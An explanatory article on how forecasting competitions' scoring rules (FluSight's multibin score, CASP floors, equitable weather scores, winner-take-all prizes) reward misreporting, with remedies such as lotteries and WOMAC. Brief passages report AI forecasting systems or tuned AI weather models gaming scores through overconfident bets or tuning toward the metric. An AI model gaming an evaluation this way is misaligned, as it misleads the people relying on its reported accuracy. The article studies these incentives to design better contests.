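Since the 2013/14 season, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run an influenza forecasting contest called FluSight. Teams forecast, one to four weeks ahead, what percentage of doctor visits would be for influenza-like illness. They also forecast when the season would start, when it would peak, and how high the peak would be. For each question, a team divided its probability among weeks, or among "bins" of values 0.1 percentage points wide.

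The ordinary logarithmic score counts only the probability that a team gave to the bin that came true. FluSight's multibin version also counted the probability in the d bins on either side. If the true value fell in bin y, the score was

ln(p_(y−d) + … + p_y + … + p_(y+d)).

CDC set d at 5 for the percentages and 1 for the weeks. Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018), in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, say that CDC designed the score with advice from the participants. The margin was meant to cover errors too small to have much effect on policymakers' decisions.

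Suppose that the peak must come in one of five weeks, and a forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With credit for adjacent weeks, an honest report earns credit for 0.3, 0.7, 0.8, 0.7 or 0.3, depending on which week turns out to be the peak. Its expected score is

0.2 ln 0.3 + 0.4 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = −0.473.

If the forecaster instead reports 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, the expected score is

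0.2 ln(1/3) + 0.4 ln(2/3) + 0.4 ln 1 = −0.382.

Higher scores are better, and the forecaster gets the best expected score by assigning zero probability to two weeks that she thinks have a combined 20% chance. Under the ordinary logarithmic score, this would risk an infinite penalty.

The rule for the ends of the range could make gaming easier. Under the rules for an early round in CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, if the peak came in the first or last week, forecasters got credit for the probability they had put on the first three or last three weeks, respectively. If the contest had covered only five weeks, every group of three would have included the middle week, so a forecaster who put 100% on it would have got a perfect score whichever week the peak came. The real contest had many more weeks, so this loophole mattered only near the ends.

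### Why narrower forecasts scored better

Bracher (2021), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions*, explains the incentive by "blurring" a forecast. Blurring replaces the probability in each bin with the average over that bin and its d neighbours on each side. The multibin score is then

ln(blurred probability of the true bin) + ln(2d + 1).

The second term is the same for every forecast, so the multibin score amounts to an ordinary logarithmic score for the blurred forecast. The forecaster does best if the blurred forecast matches her belief, so she has to submit a forecast narrower than her belief.

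In the five-week example, the best report blurs to 11%, 22%, 33%, 22% and 11%, which is close to the forecaster's belief. The honest report blurs to 10%, 23%, 27%, 23% and 10%, and the other 7% falls in weeks she considers impossible.

Bracher worked out the best reports for several other beliefs about the peak week, with these results:

| Belief about weeks 2 to 6 | Best report | Honest score | Best score |
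|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 100% on week 4 | −0.270 | 0 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 50% on week 3, 50% on week 5 | −0.637 | −0.462 |
| 60%, 20%, 12.5%, 5%, 2.5% | 91% on week 3, 9% on week 5 | −0.417 | −0.256 |

In the second row, the best report gives no probability to the week the forecaster thinks most likely. In the third, she expects a peak in week 2 but should say she is almost sure of week 3.

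If every team tuned its forecasts perfectly, health officials could blur them to recover roughly what the teams believed. But if only some teams tune theirs, officials don't know which forecasts to blur.

### What tuning was worth on real forecasts

Bracher also tested the strategy on forecasts from Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose method had done very well in the contest for several years. He treated the laboratory's national forecasts for 2016/17 as its honest beliefs, calculated the best report for each, and scored both versions against what happened. The tuned forecasts scored better on all seven targets. The largest improvement was for forecasts one week ahead, from −0.30 to −0.19, and the smallest was for the height of the peak, from −0.62 to −0.59.

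The average improvement was 0.06. For comparison, *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.* (Reich, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) describes a weighted combination of 21 models that placed second in the 2017/18 contest. It beat CDC's simple average of all submitted models by about 0.05 on the same scale. The figures cover different seasons and regions, but they suggest tuning could have changed the ranking.

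The tuned forecasts would have been of little use for epidemic planning. The one-week-ahead forecasts were isolated spikes, because each spike earned credit across 11 bins.

Bracher strongly doubts that any team gamed the score on purpose, but points out that it could happen by accident through cross-validation. In this common procedure, a modeller forecasts each past season using data from the others, and keeps the version of the model with the best average score. If the score favours narrow forecasts, the modeller will tend to choose an overconfident model and may sincerely believe it is more accurate.

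Reich and colleagues chose how to combine their models by cross-validation, comparing the multibin scores of five weighting methods over seven past seasons. The best two scored 0.406 and 0.404, expressed as average credited probabilities rather than logarithms. There is little sign that choosing by this score made the forecasts too narrow. The chosen combination was somewhat overconfident about peaks in 2017/18, but its forecasts had often been too wide over the seven earlier seasons. Averaging many models tends to widen a forecast, which probably limited any narrowing.

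Brooks and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their model weights with the ordinary logarithmic score, because it is proper. CDC judged the 2015/16 contest only by the multibin score, but still ranked their system the most accurate of that season's 14 submissions.

### Interpretability and the change of score

The organisers defended the multibin score mainly on the grounds that health officials could understand it. If a team's average score is −0.51, then e^(−0.51) = 0.60, so the team typically put about 60% of its probability close enough to the truth for practical purposes. The ordinary score can't be interpreted this simply, because it depends on how narrow the bins are. The multibin score also changed less when CDC later corrected its data.

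These are real advantages, but the 60% figure is informative only if the forecasts are honest. In the five-week example, the honest report converts to 62% and the tuned one to 68%, although both are based on the same knowledge. Bracher recommends ranking teams by a proper score and publishing alongside it measures that are easier to interpret. This seems clearly better, since officials would still get their 60% figure and teams would have no reason to inflate it.

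Another option is to apply the ordinary logarithmic score to wider, fixed bins. This is proper for the probabilities of the wide bins, but a forecast just across a boundary from the true value would count as a complete miss, which the multibin score was designed to avoid.

The CDC began scoring only the bin that came true in 2019/20. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to a 2019 letter by Bracher and the organisers' response. By 2021/22 the contest had moved to forecasting hospital admissions, and *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) used the weighted interval score.

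For this score, each team gives a median and several ranges, such as one that it thinks has an 80% chance of containing the outcome. If a range runs from l to u and should miss with probability α, its penalty is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of the outcome outside the range).

An 80% range has α = 0.2, so its penalty is one point for each unit of width plus ten points for each unit by which the outcome falls outside it. The weighted interval score is a weighted average of these penalties and the error of the median.

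The weighted interval score is proper, and it still gives partial credit for near misses. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) compares two forecasts, with averages of 60 and 80 cases, when the outcome is 190. The second forecast does better on the weighted interval score, with a penalty of 87.8 compared with 103.9, because it is closer. The first does slightly better on the logarithmic score because it is more spread out and gives 190 a higher probability.

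### Cutting off the logarithmic score

FluSight also replaced any logarithmic score below −10 with −10, so that one forecast of zero probability could not ruin a team's average. According to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, this cut-off remained after CDC dropped the multibin score. CDC's early rules also gave missing forecasts −10, so a team could not gain by skipping one.

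Bracher and colleagues note that the cut-off makes the score improper. A forecaster who gives an outcome a probability of e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, already gets the lowest possible score if it happens. Reducing that probability to zero doesn't lower the score, and the forecaster can add it to a likelier outcome. For a yes/no question, reporting zero raises the expected score if the forecaster believes the chance is below about e^(−9), or 1 in 8,100.

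The possible gain in FluSight was very small. Forecasts of the percentages had 131 bins. Even if 130 of them had the probability that gains most from this trick, the expected score would rise by only about 0.006, a tenth of the average improvement in Bracher's test.

A cut-off nearer to zero would do more harm. If it were −3, a forecaster who believed an event had a 10% chance would do best to report 0%, for an expected score of −0.300 instead of the −0.325 from an honest report. Organisers can avoid this by setting a minimum probability for every outcome, such as 0.1%. Honest reports then remain optimal for anyone whose beliefs are all above the minimum, and no score is infinite.

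### Floors under CASP's z-scores

CASP scores protein structures rather than probabilities, but its scoring can also reward a group for submitting a structure that it doesn't expect to be its best. Some proteins are much harder to model than others, so the assessors convert each accuracy measure into a z-score, the number of standard deviations a model is above or below the average for that target. They then leave out models more than two standard deviations below the average, recalculate the z-scores, raise any score below a chosen floor to that floor, and add up each group's scores.

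Suppose a group can submit either a safe model with a z-score of 0.3 or a risky model with a 30% chance of scoring +2 and a 70% chance of scoring −1.5.

| Floor | Safe model | Risky model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.6 |
| −2 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1.5 = −0.45 |

The group should submit the risky model if its chance of success is more than 15% with a floor at zero, or more than 51% with a floor at −2.

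CASP has used both floors. *Evaluation of the template-based modeling in CASP12* (Kryshtafovych, Monastyrskyy and colleagues, 2018) explains that the organisers of CASP12, the 2016 round, chose zero so that groups trying novel methods would not lose too much when those methods failed. For CASP16, Yuan and colleagues tried both and preferred −2. Most groups now predict most single proteins correctly, and the lower floor separated them better by rewarding consistently good models.

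A floor of −2 still limits how much a very bad prediction can lower a group's score, so it can reward some bad gambles. A model with a 60% chance of scoring +2 and a 40% chance of scoring −5 averages −0.8 without the floor. The floor raises this average to 0.4, which beats the safe model.

The choice of floor should depend on what the ranking is for. If organisers want to find new ideas, a method that occasionally does something no other method can may deserve a high place. For a biologist who needs a model of one particular protein, the method's failures matter too, so the lower floor would be more useful.

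The difference can be dramatic. CASP's *TS Analysis* gives both versions for the 82 groups in the 1998 round, recalculated in 2019 with newer software:

| Group | Total with a floor at 0 | Total with a floor at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| XU-YING | 21.7 (1st) | 3.8 (17th) |
| JONES | 20.0 (2nd) | 17.3 (1st) |
| REVA-BORIS | 4.6 (33rd) | −20.0 (82nd) |

XU-YING came about 40th by average score under either floor. Its first place depended on adding up many results, none of which could count against it when the floor was zero. Dividing its total by its average gives 62 results for 36 protein domains, so the table seems to count some domains more than once. By contrast, Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the CASP12 ranking changed little when the z-scores were calculated in different ways. The floor matters most when groups have many results far below average.

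Organisers have to choose the score for missing models together with the floor, the lowest score a submitted model can get. Missing models scored 0 in CASP12 and −2 in CASP16, which was the floor in each round. But under the CASP12 rule, a group that skipped a target got the same score as one that submitted a slightly below-average model. A third of CASP12's ranking formula was also based on how well groups estimated the errors in their own models, and a group that gave no estimates got 0 for that part, the same as one whose estimates were below average.

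In the 1998 table, groups don't seem to have lost points for targets they didn't predict. With scores floored at −2, BAKER came third after predicting 18 domains, while SJOLANDER-THOMAS came 14th after predicting 27. If groups had lost two points for each missing domain, BAKER would have lost 18 more points than SJOLANDER-THOMAS and finished below it.

Combining several measures makes it harder to tune a model to the formula. Yuan and colleagues used nine, with weights between 1/16 and 1/6, and found that removing any one of them left the ranking nearly the same. However, the ranking changed considerably when they gave more weight to the measure of whether a model obeys physical and chemical rules, which has little connection with whether the structure is correct. The assessors kept its weight at 1/16 so that a group could not gain a lot by polishing the geometry of a wrong structure.

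### Misreporting and adjusting a system

A forecaster who misreports does so deliberately, before the event. A developer can get the same result by adjusting a system until its scores on past events improve, without holding a belief that differs from the forecast. In *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, Taggart and Loveday (2026) analyse a family of weather scores that can encourage both practices.

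An equitable score gives every constant forecast the same expected score, calculated from how often each kind of weather occurs at that place. Someone who always forecasts "dry" in a desert therefore does no better on average than someone who always forecasts "rain". This is a reasonable way to deny credit to an ignorant predictor who repeats the most common outcome.

In a simple yes/no version, the penalty for failing to forecast rain equals the share of days that are dry, and the penalty for a false alarm equals the share that are rainy. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow.

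| Place | Expected penalty for "rain" | Expected penalty for "dry" |
|---|---|---|
| Rain on 10% of days | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| Rain on 60% of days | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |

The best forecast is "rain" whenever the chance of rain is higher than usual for that place. With the same belief about the chance of rain in both places, the forecaster should therefore say "rain" in the dry place and "dry" in the wet one. Taggart and Loveday find a similar effect in SEEPS, a score that meteorologists widely use to compare rainfall forecasts from physics-based and AI models. SEEPS can favour much wetter forecasts in dry climates and much drier ones in wet climates.

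A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 30% can honestly say "rain" if the organisers have told everyone to forecast rain when it is more likely than usual. Without such an instruction, users will probably take "rain" to mean that rain is more likely than not. Organisers who ask for a single answer should tell forecasters how to convert their probabilities into one.

Taggart and Loveday warn that developers can raise a system's score by tuning it towards whatever the score rewards, even if it has no better information about the weather. Unlike a human forecaster who misreports, a system tuned this way from the start may not have a more honest forecast that organisers could ask for. Organisers could check whether an improvement in SEEPS also appears under a strictly proper score for the system's probabilities. If it doesn't, the improvement probably came from tuning.

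A score can also be proper without being strictly proper, which means that misreporting never improves a forecaster's expected score but doesn't always lower it. Taggart and Loveday show that their family of equitable scores has this property when forecasters report full probabilities. In the yes/no version, if it rains on 10% of days, forecasts of 15% and 95% always get the same score, so a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 15% can exaggerate it to 95% without penalty.

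### Testing a score before using it

Organisers can find most of these faults before a competition starts, using the method that Bracher applied to FluSight:

1. Write the complete scoring rule as a program, including any floors, cut-offs, special treatment of the ends of the range and penalties for missing answers.
2. Choose a varied set of plausible beliefs. They should include narrow, wide and lopsided ones, some with two peaks, some near the ends of the range and some with very unlikely outcomes. Real forecasts from an earlier round are a good source.
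3. For each belief, calculate the expected score of an honest report.
4. Have the computer search for the report with the best expected score under the same belief. The search should include leaving the question blank.
5. Compare the best report with the belief, and its score with the honest score. Also look for reports that are very different from the belief but score just as well.

For the five-week belief used earlier, the test gives these results:

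| Scoring rule | Best report (%) | Honest score | Best score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logarithmic | 10, 20, 40, 20, 10 | −1.471 | −1.471 | 0 |
| Logarithmic, cut off at −10 | 10, 20, 40, 20, 10 | −1.471 | −1.471 | 0 |
| Logarithmic, cut off at −3 | 0, 25, 50, 25, 0 | −1.471 | −1.432 | 0.039 |
| Multibin | 0, 33, 33, 33, 0 | −0.473 | −0.382 | 0.091 |
| Multibin with CDC's early rule for the ends | 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 | −0.303 | 0 | 0.303 |

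The cut-off at −10 passes here only because the belief has no very unlikely outcomes, so organisers need to try several beliefs. Even then, passing doesn't prove that a score is proper, but a single failure proves that it isn't.

For a competition like CASP, organisers can test the scoring rule on pairs of models instead of beliefs. They can pair a safe model with a risky one and check whether the one they would want a group to submit scores higher.

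If a score fails, the organisers should compare the gain with the usual gaps between leading competitors. A gain of 0.006 would rarely matter in a contest where the leaders are 0.05 apart, but a gain of 0.06 could decide it.

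## Why a prize for first place rewards extreme predictions

Even under a formula that passes this test, forecasters have a reason to misreport their beliefs if the reward depends on rank, as it does in most competitions. The reward can be money, a job offer or a title. Witkowski and colleagues note that the Good Judgment Project named its top 2% "superforecasters" and paid for their travel to a conference.

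### One question and 100 forecasters

Suppose that 100 forecasters all believe an event has a 60% chance, and the best Brier score wins a prize. If they all report 60%, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 1% chance of winning. If one of them reports 61% instead and the event happens, her forecast is closer to the outcome than the other 99 and she wins alone. Misreporting raises her chance of winning from 1% to 60% and worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

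Any report above 60%, including 100%, would do equally well, because the prize depends only on who is closest to the outcome, not on the margin.

Her rivals can work this out too. If they all move to 61%, she should report 62%, and so on up to 100%. But once almost everyone reports 100%, a forecaster who reports 0% has a 40% chance of winning alone, because that is the chance that the event doesn't happen. When 60 forecasters report 100%, 40 report 0% and none reports the actual probability of 60%, each has a 1% chance of winning (0.6/60 or 0.4/40) and can't do better by switching.

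Adding questions doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose a contest has 50 independent questions, and 99 rivals report their honest belief of 70% on every one. A forecaster who reports 71% on every question wins alone if at least 36 of the 50 events happen, which has a probability of about 45%.

When forecasters predict a quantity instead of a yes/no event, the best misreport can be a small one. Witkowski and colleagues imagine three forecasters predicting a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where the closest prediction wins. If all three say 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one switches to slightly less than 0.5 while the others stay, that forecaster wins almost half the time, but switching to 0 would reduce this to a quarter.

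### Wanting both a good score and first place

Forecasters often care about their score as well as their rank. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler analyse a game in which two forecasters predict one event and each wants both to score well and to beat the other. They show that a competitive forecaster should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one they believe.

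A simple case shows how much. Suppose a forecaster believes the event has probability q and thinks her rival's report is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whether or not the event happens. If she reports p, she wins with probability p if the event happens and 1 − p if it doesn't. Suppose also that winning is worth b points of Brier score to her. Apart from a constant, her expected reward is

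−(p − q)² + b[qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)],

which is highest at

p = q + b(q − 1/2),

or at 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. With b = 0.5, a forecaster who believes 70% should report 80%. With b = 1.5, she should report 100%.

Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that a prize for first place can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, because it rewards extreme predictions. A reader who knows about this incentive can correct for it only by estimating how much each forecaster wants to win.

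Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model in which exaggeration can improve a simple average of the forecasts. Each honest forecaster has only part of the evidence, so an average of honest reports can be too close to 50%. But organisers can correct this themselves, and more advanced ways of combining honest forecasts consistently beat simple averaging in practice. It therefore seems better to collect honest reports and adjust the average than to hope that competitors exaggerate by the right amount.

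### Competitors who played for a prize

Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, runs a yearly contest to predict the American college basketball tournament. Entrants give a probability for every possible pairing of teams and may submit two entries. The statistician Andrew Landgraf won in 2017, beating more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*.

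In an interview quoted by Witkowski and colleagues, Landgraf said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize by finishing in the top five. According to an excerpt in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he simulated the tournament and the rival entries 10,000 times. He put his chance of a top-five place at 15% if he submitted his best estimates, and at 25% with two optimised entries. Some of that gain comes from having a second entry, so the figures don't isolate the effect of misreporting.

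The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest also said this openly: "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes this and the winner's rule of thumb, which was to divide the chance that a set of predictions is right by the number of competitors with similar predictions. This is the same calculation as 0.6/60 and 0.4/40 in the example with 100 forecasters.

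Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found the same incentive in tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus, which paid the top few places. They add that such prizes discourage forecasters from sharing information, since helping a rival lowers their own chance of winning. According to Paleka and colleagues, Sempere and Lawsen showed that the problem arises even when the questions are unrelated, and that contradicting other forecasters is one way to exploit it.

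### Staking a contest on one hidden factor

If the answers to many questions depend on the same event, a forecaster can bet on that event across the whole contest. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an AI system asked in September 2024 about American politics and economics in 2025. One question might be whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments. An honest forecaster estimates the probability of this under each possible winner of the 2024 presidential election and averages the two. A forecaster who wants to top the ranking should assume that one candidate will win and answer every question accordingly.

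They illustrate this with coins. A hidden fair coin decides whether all the other coins in the contest land heads with probability 2/3 or with probability 1/3. Before any flips, the honest forecast for each coin is therefore 1/2. Two other forecasters bet on the hidden coin, one by always reporting 2/3 and the other by always reporting 1/3. Their expected logarithmic scores per flip are:

| Forecast of heads | If the coins favour heads | If the coins favour tails | Average |
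|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best expected score but rarely wins a long contest. With ten flips, she comes first only if exactly five land heads, which happens about 14% of the time. With 100 flips, her chance falls to about 4%, and each of the others wins about 48% of the time.

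Extreme predictions can win even if nobody makes them on purpose. If 20 AI systems lean in different directions on the hidden question, the top scorer will probably be one that was overconfident in the right direction, and its score will overstate how well it would do next time. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current systems behave this way, because they often answer related questions inconsistently.

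The problem is smaller if forecasters see each result before making the next prediction because, as *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) notes, they can then update their beliefs. In the coin contest, every head doubles the odds that the coins favour heads, and every tail halves them. After 20 heads and ten tails, the odds are 1,024 to 1, so the honest forecaster will also be reporting almost 2/3. Over 100 flips, she would finish at most 0.69 points behind the better of the two gamblers, compared with a typical gap of 5.7 points if she had to predict every flip in advance. But she would still finish behind, so a prize for first place would go to a gambler.

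Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with different starting dates as well as different questions, so that the 2024 election is uncertain in only one of them. With five periods and five independent hidden factors, a gambler would have a 1 in 32 chance of guessing them all correctly. This works well against a single gambler, but if 100 systems gambled at random, about three would get all five right.

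### Why a longer contest may not reward honesty

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that having many independent questions in a contest does not guarantee that honesty is the best strategy, as many people assume it does, and that the best forecaster may want to make her forecasts less extreme.

Suppose there are 100 coins, each with a 60% chance of landing on one side. One forecaster knows which side each coin favours. Her rivals don't, so they report 50% for every coin. If she honestly reports 60% for the favoured sides, she beats them only if more than 55 coins land her way, which happens 82% of the time. If she reports 55%, she needs only 53 and wins 94% of the time. This worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0025 per question, but her expected lead is large enough that she still wins more often.

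Monroe and colleagues prove a general version for contests with more than 21 questions in which one forecaster knows sufficiently more than her rivals. If everyone is nearly honest, she does better by moving halfway towards her rivals' forecasts, however many questions there are, so the forecasters can't all settle on nearly honest reports. The gain can be tiny, however, when she knows far more than her rivals. If she knew that each coin favoured one side by 90% to 10%, honest forecasts would win her a contest of only 32 coins 99.9% of the time.

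They also prove a result in favour of honesty for two fairly evenly matched forecasters. Each must be uncertain about the other's reports, the difference between their total scores must vary enough, and each must think her own chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80%. In that range, each extra point of score adds about the same amount to the chance of winning. A forecaster who wants to win should therefore try to maximise her expected score, which under a proper scoring rule means reporting honestly.

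The largest misreport worth making on any question shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about 16 times as many questions. But a longer contest also separates forecasters of different skill, and once one is clearly ahead, this mathematical result no longer applies. The proof covers only two contestants. With more, each has to beat the best of the others, which usually takes an exceptionally high score, and Monroe and colleagues expect even skilled forecasters to exaggerate, which fits what the two prize-winners said.

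The best forecaster can still win when competitors misreport. In the example, hedging makes the informed forecaster more likely to win. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that with enough questions the best forecaster usually wins even if many competitors misreport. The ranking could then be useful to an employer, even though the reported probabilities would mislead anyone who relied on them.

### Large fields that report certainties

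In *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (February 2026), Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues worked out what happens when many forecasters compete for one prize. They looked for an equilibrium, where no forecaster can improve her chance of winning by changing only her own report. The opening example, in which 60 forecasters report 100% and 40 report 0%, is an equilibrium.

Their result assumes that all the forecasters have the same belief about the outcomes, know that they share it, and care only about winning. It also requires a large number of forecasters. Let p₀ be the probability of the least likely combination of answers to all the questions.

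- If there are more than 1/p₀ forecasters and each chooses a fixed report, then in every equilibrium they all report 0% or 100% on every question. Such an equilibrium is certain to exist once there are at least 2/p₀ of them.
- If they all choose their reports at random in the same way, the field must be larger than both 43 and 32 ln(1/p₀)/p₀. In equilibrium, each forecaster then draws one combination of answers and reports it with complete certainty. She draws each combination with almost exactly the probability she believes it has, to within one divided by the number of forecasters.

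In the opening example, p₀ is 0.4, so the second condition requires at least 74 forecasters, and 100 is enough. Each forecaster would report 100% with a probability between 59% and 61%, and 0% otherwise.

The winner is then whoever drew the right answer, and her report is almost no evidence of how likely the event was. An organiser could still recover the shared belief by averaging all the reports, because about 60% of them are "yes". Frongillo and colleagues also point out that an extreme forecast may come from a well-informed strategist, so a judge shouldn't assume that its author was guessing.

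Few real contests have enough entrants for this result to apply, because the number required rises steeply with the number of questions. Each extra yes/no question at least halves the largest possible value of p₀. With ten independent questions at even odds, p₀ is 1/1,024, and the two conditions require 2,048 and about 227,000 forecasters. With 50 questions, even the smaller number is over two quadrillion. For contests with fewer entrants, Frongillo and colleagues expect that forecasters may do better with less extreme reports, but they have not worked out what those reports would be.

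### Drawing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly better than every misreport. Suppose a competition has one yes/no question and a forecaster's rivals have already submitted their reports. Any report she makes will always win, never win, win only if the event happens, or win only if it doesn't. There are infinitely many possible reports but only these four results, so many different reports must give her exactly the same chance of winning.

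They therefore use a lottery, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF). Let Rᵢ be forecaster i's score on a scale from 0 to 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score. With n forecasters, her chance of winning the prize is

1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average score of the other forecasters).

Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning the prize, and the organisers raise or lower that chance according to how well she did compared with the others. The chances always add up to 1. The idea of comparing each forecaster with the average of the others comes from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*.

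A forecaster's own report affects only Rᵢ in this formula. Her expected chance of winning therefore rises linearly with her expected score, which is highest under a proper scoring rule when she reports honestly. In the opening example, an honest forecaster has a 1% chance of winning. Reporting 100% lowers her expected score by 0.16, so her chance falls to 0.84%.

Giving each forecaster lottery tickets in proportion to her score would not reward honest reporting. If 99 rivals report a 60% chance of an event, they score 0.84 each when it happens and 0.64 when it doesn't. Each ticket is more likely to win when the event doesn't happen, because fewer tickets are given out. A forecaster who believes the chance is 60% therefore maximizes her chance of winning by reporting about 53%.

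When there are several questions, ELF averages a forecaster's chances of winning across them. Forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe, even if the questions are related, so betting on a hidden factor only lowers their chance of winning.

The drawback is that skill hardly affects who wins. No forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, where n is the number of competitors, so the limit is 2% in a field of 100. A perfect forecaster competing against 99 people who always say 50% has only a 1.25% chance. A newspaper would probably not report such a winner as the best forecaster in the country.

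Witkowski and colleagues offer a second version for independent questions. It holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But this version guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe that the questions are independent, and it needs a very large number of questions. If one of 100 forecasters scores 0.05 better per question than the others, who are all equally good, she wins each lottery with probability 1.05%, compared with 1% for a typical rival. It would take about 330,000 questions for her expected lead over one particular rival to reach two standard deviations. If the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.3, her expected lead in total score would reach two standard deviations after 144 questions.

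Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, need far fewer questions because they settle for reports that are nearly honest. Their lottery depends on total scores and strongly favours the leaders. In one form, a forecaster's chance of winning is proportional to

e^(η × total score),

where the organisers choose η. With η = 0.1, someone ten points ahead of a rival is 2.7 times as likely to win, and someone 50 points ahead is about 150 times as likely. One question can change a total by at most one point. Over such a short range the curve is almost a straight line, so forecasters have little to gain from misreporting. A larger η makes the best forecaster more likely to win but weakens this protection.

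To pick a forecaster whose accuracy is within ε of the best in a field of n, this method needs a number of questions proportional to ln(n)/ε². Picking the highest total requires the same rate when everyone is honest. ELF's version with separate lotteries needs a number proportional to n ln n, according to *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025). If the field grows from 100 to 10,000 forecasters, this method needs twice as many questions, while that version of ELF needs 200 times as many.

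Srinivasan and colleagues knew of no meaningful competition that had used either method. They think one important reason is that organisers don't want to choose winners at random.

### Scoring forecasters against their best rivals

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a method without a lottery, WOMAC, which stands for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd". They blame much of the problem on the luck in single outcomes. Suppose an event had a 5% chance and happened anyway. A forecaster who said 6% gets a terrible Brier score of 0.88, while someone who foolishly said 90% gets 0.01. WOMAC compares forecasters with an estimate of the probability instead:

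1. For each forecaster, set her own predictions aside and rank the others by how accurate they were against the actual outcomes.
2. Average the predictions of the most accurate ones, such as the top 5%.
3. Score the forecaster by the squared distance between her predictions and these averages.
4. Give the prize to the forecaster with the smallest total.

If the leading rivals averaged 4% in the example above, the forecaster who said 6% would lose only 0.0004 points.

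The researchers tested WOMAC on data from two past competitions. A 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten provided 50 questions and 1,683 forecasters who answered them all, and an IARPA competition provided 58 questions and 304 forecasters. The researchers repeatedly scored everyone on some of the questions and checked how well those scores predicted Brier scores on ten others. WOMAC scores were better predictors than ordinary Brier scores.

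This shows that WOMAC can be better at finding good forecasters, but those contests didn't use it, so the data can't show how competitors would respond to it. The researchers prove only that honesty is an equilibrium in an ideal contest that scores everyone against the true probabilities, with independent questions and symmetrically distributed forecasting errors. They have not proved this for contests that use an average of rivals' forecasts in place of the true probabilities.

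Competitors might try to predict each other instead of the events. Srinivasan and colleagues think this is unlikely because the outcomes determine which rivals count. That is reasonable for independent questions, but it fails in the coin contest with the hidden factor. If the coins favour heads and enough forecasters bet on this, they will be the most accurate, and their average forecast will be 2/3. WOMAC will then give them a perfect score and penalise the honest forecaster who said 1/2. The researchers suggest handling related questions in separate groups, but here all the questions belong to the same group.

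### Paying everyone by score

Organisers could avoid the problem by paying every forecaster according to a proper score. Witkowski and colleagues give practical reasons why organisers rarely do this. One large prize, such as Netflix's $1 million for predicting film ratings, attracts more attention than many small payments. A single payment is also cheaper and sometimes legally simpler.

Organisers can pay by score and still keep to a fixed budget. With $10,000 and 100 forecasters, they could pay each forecaster $100 × (1 + her score − the average score of the others). Each payment equals the forecaster's expected winnings from ELF with a $10,000 prize. The table compares the rules in the opening example, where 99 rivals report 60%.

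| Rule | Report 60% (honest) | Report 61% | Report 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Brier score wins | 1% | 60% | 60% |
| ELF | 1% | 0.9999% | 0.84% |
| Exponential lottery, η = 0.1 | 1% | just under 1% | 0.985% |
| WOMAC, if the rivals' average is 60% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Payment by score | $100 | $99.99 | $84 |

Payment by score is fairer than ELF because nobody loses the money in a random draw. ELF works better when forecasters dislike risk. Under payment by score, someone who wants a steady income might report a probability closer to 50% to make her payment more predictable. With ELF's single prize, a forecaster either wins or loses, so everyone wants the highest chance of winning.

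Both rules give forecasters little reason to work hard. If everyone else always says 50%, a perfect forecaster earns $125, only $25 more than she would by copying them. Organisers who mainly want accurate probabilities could accept this and spend more on the payments.

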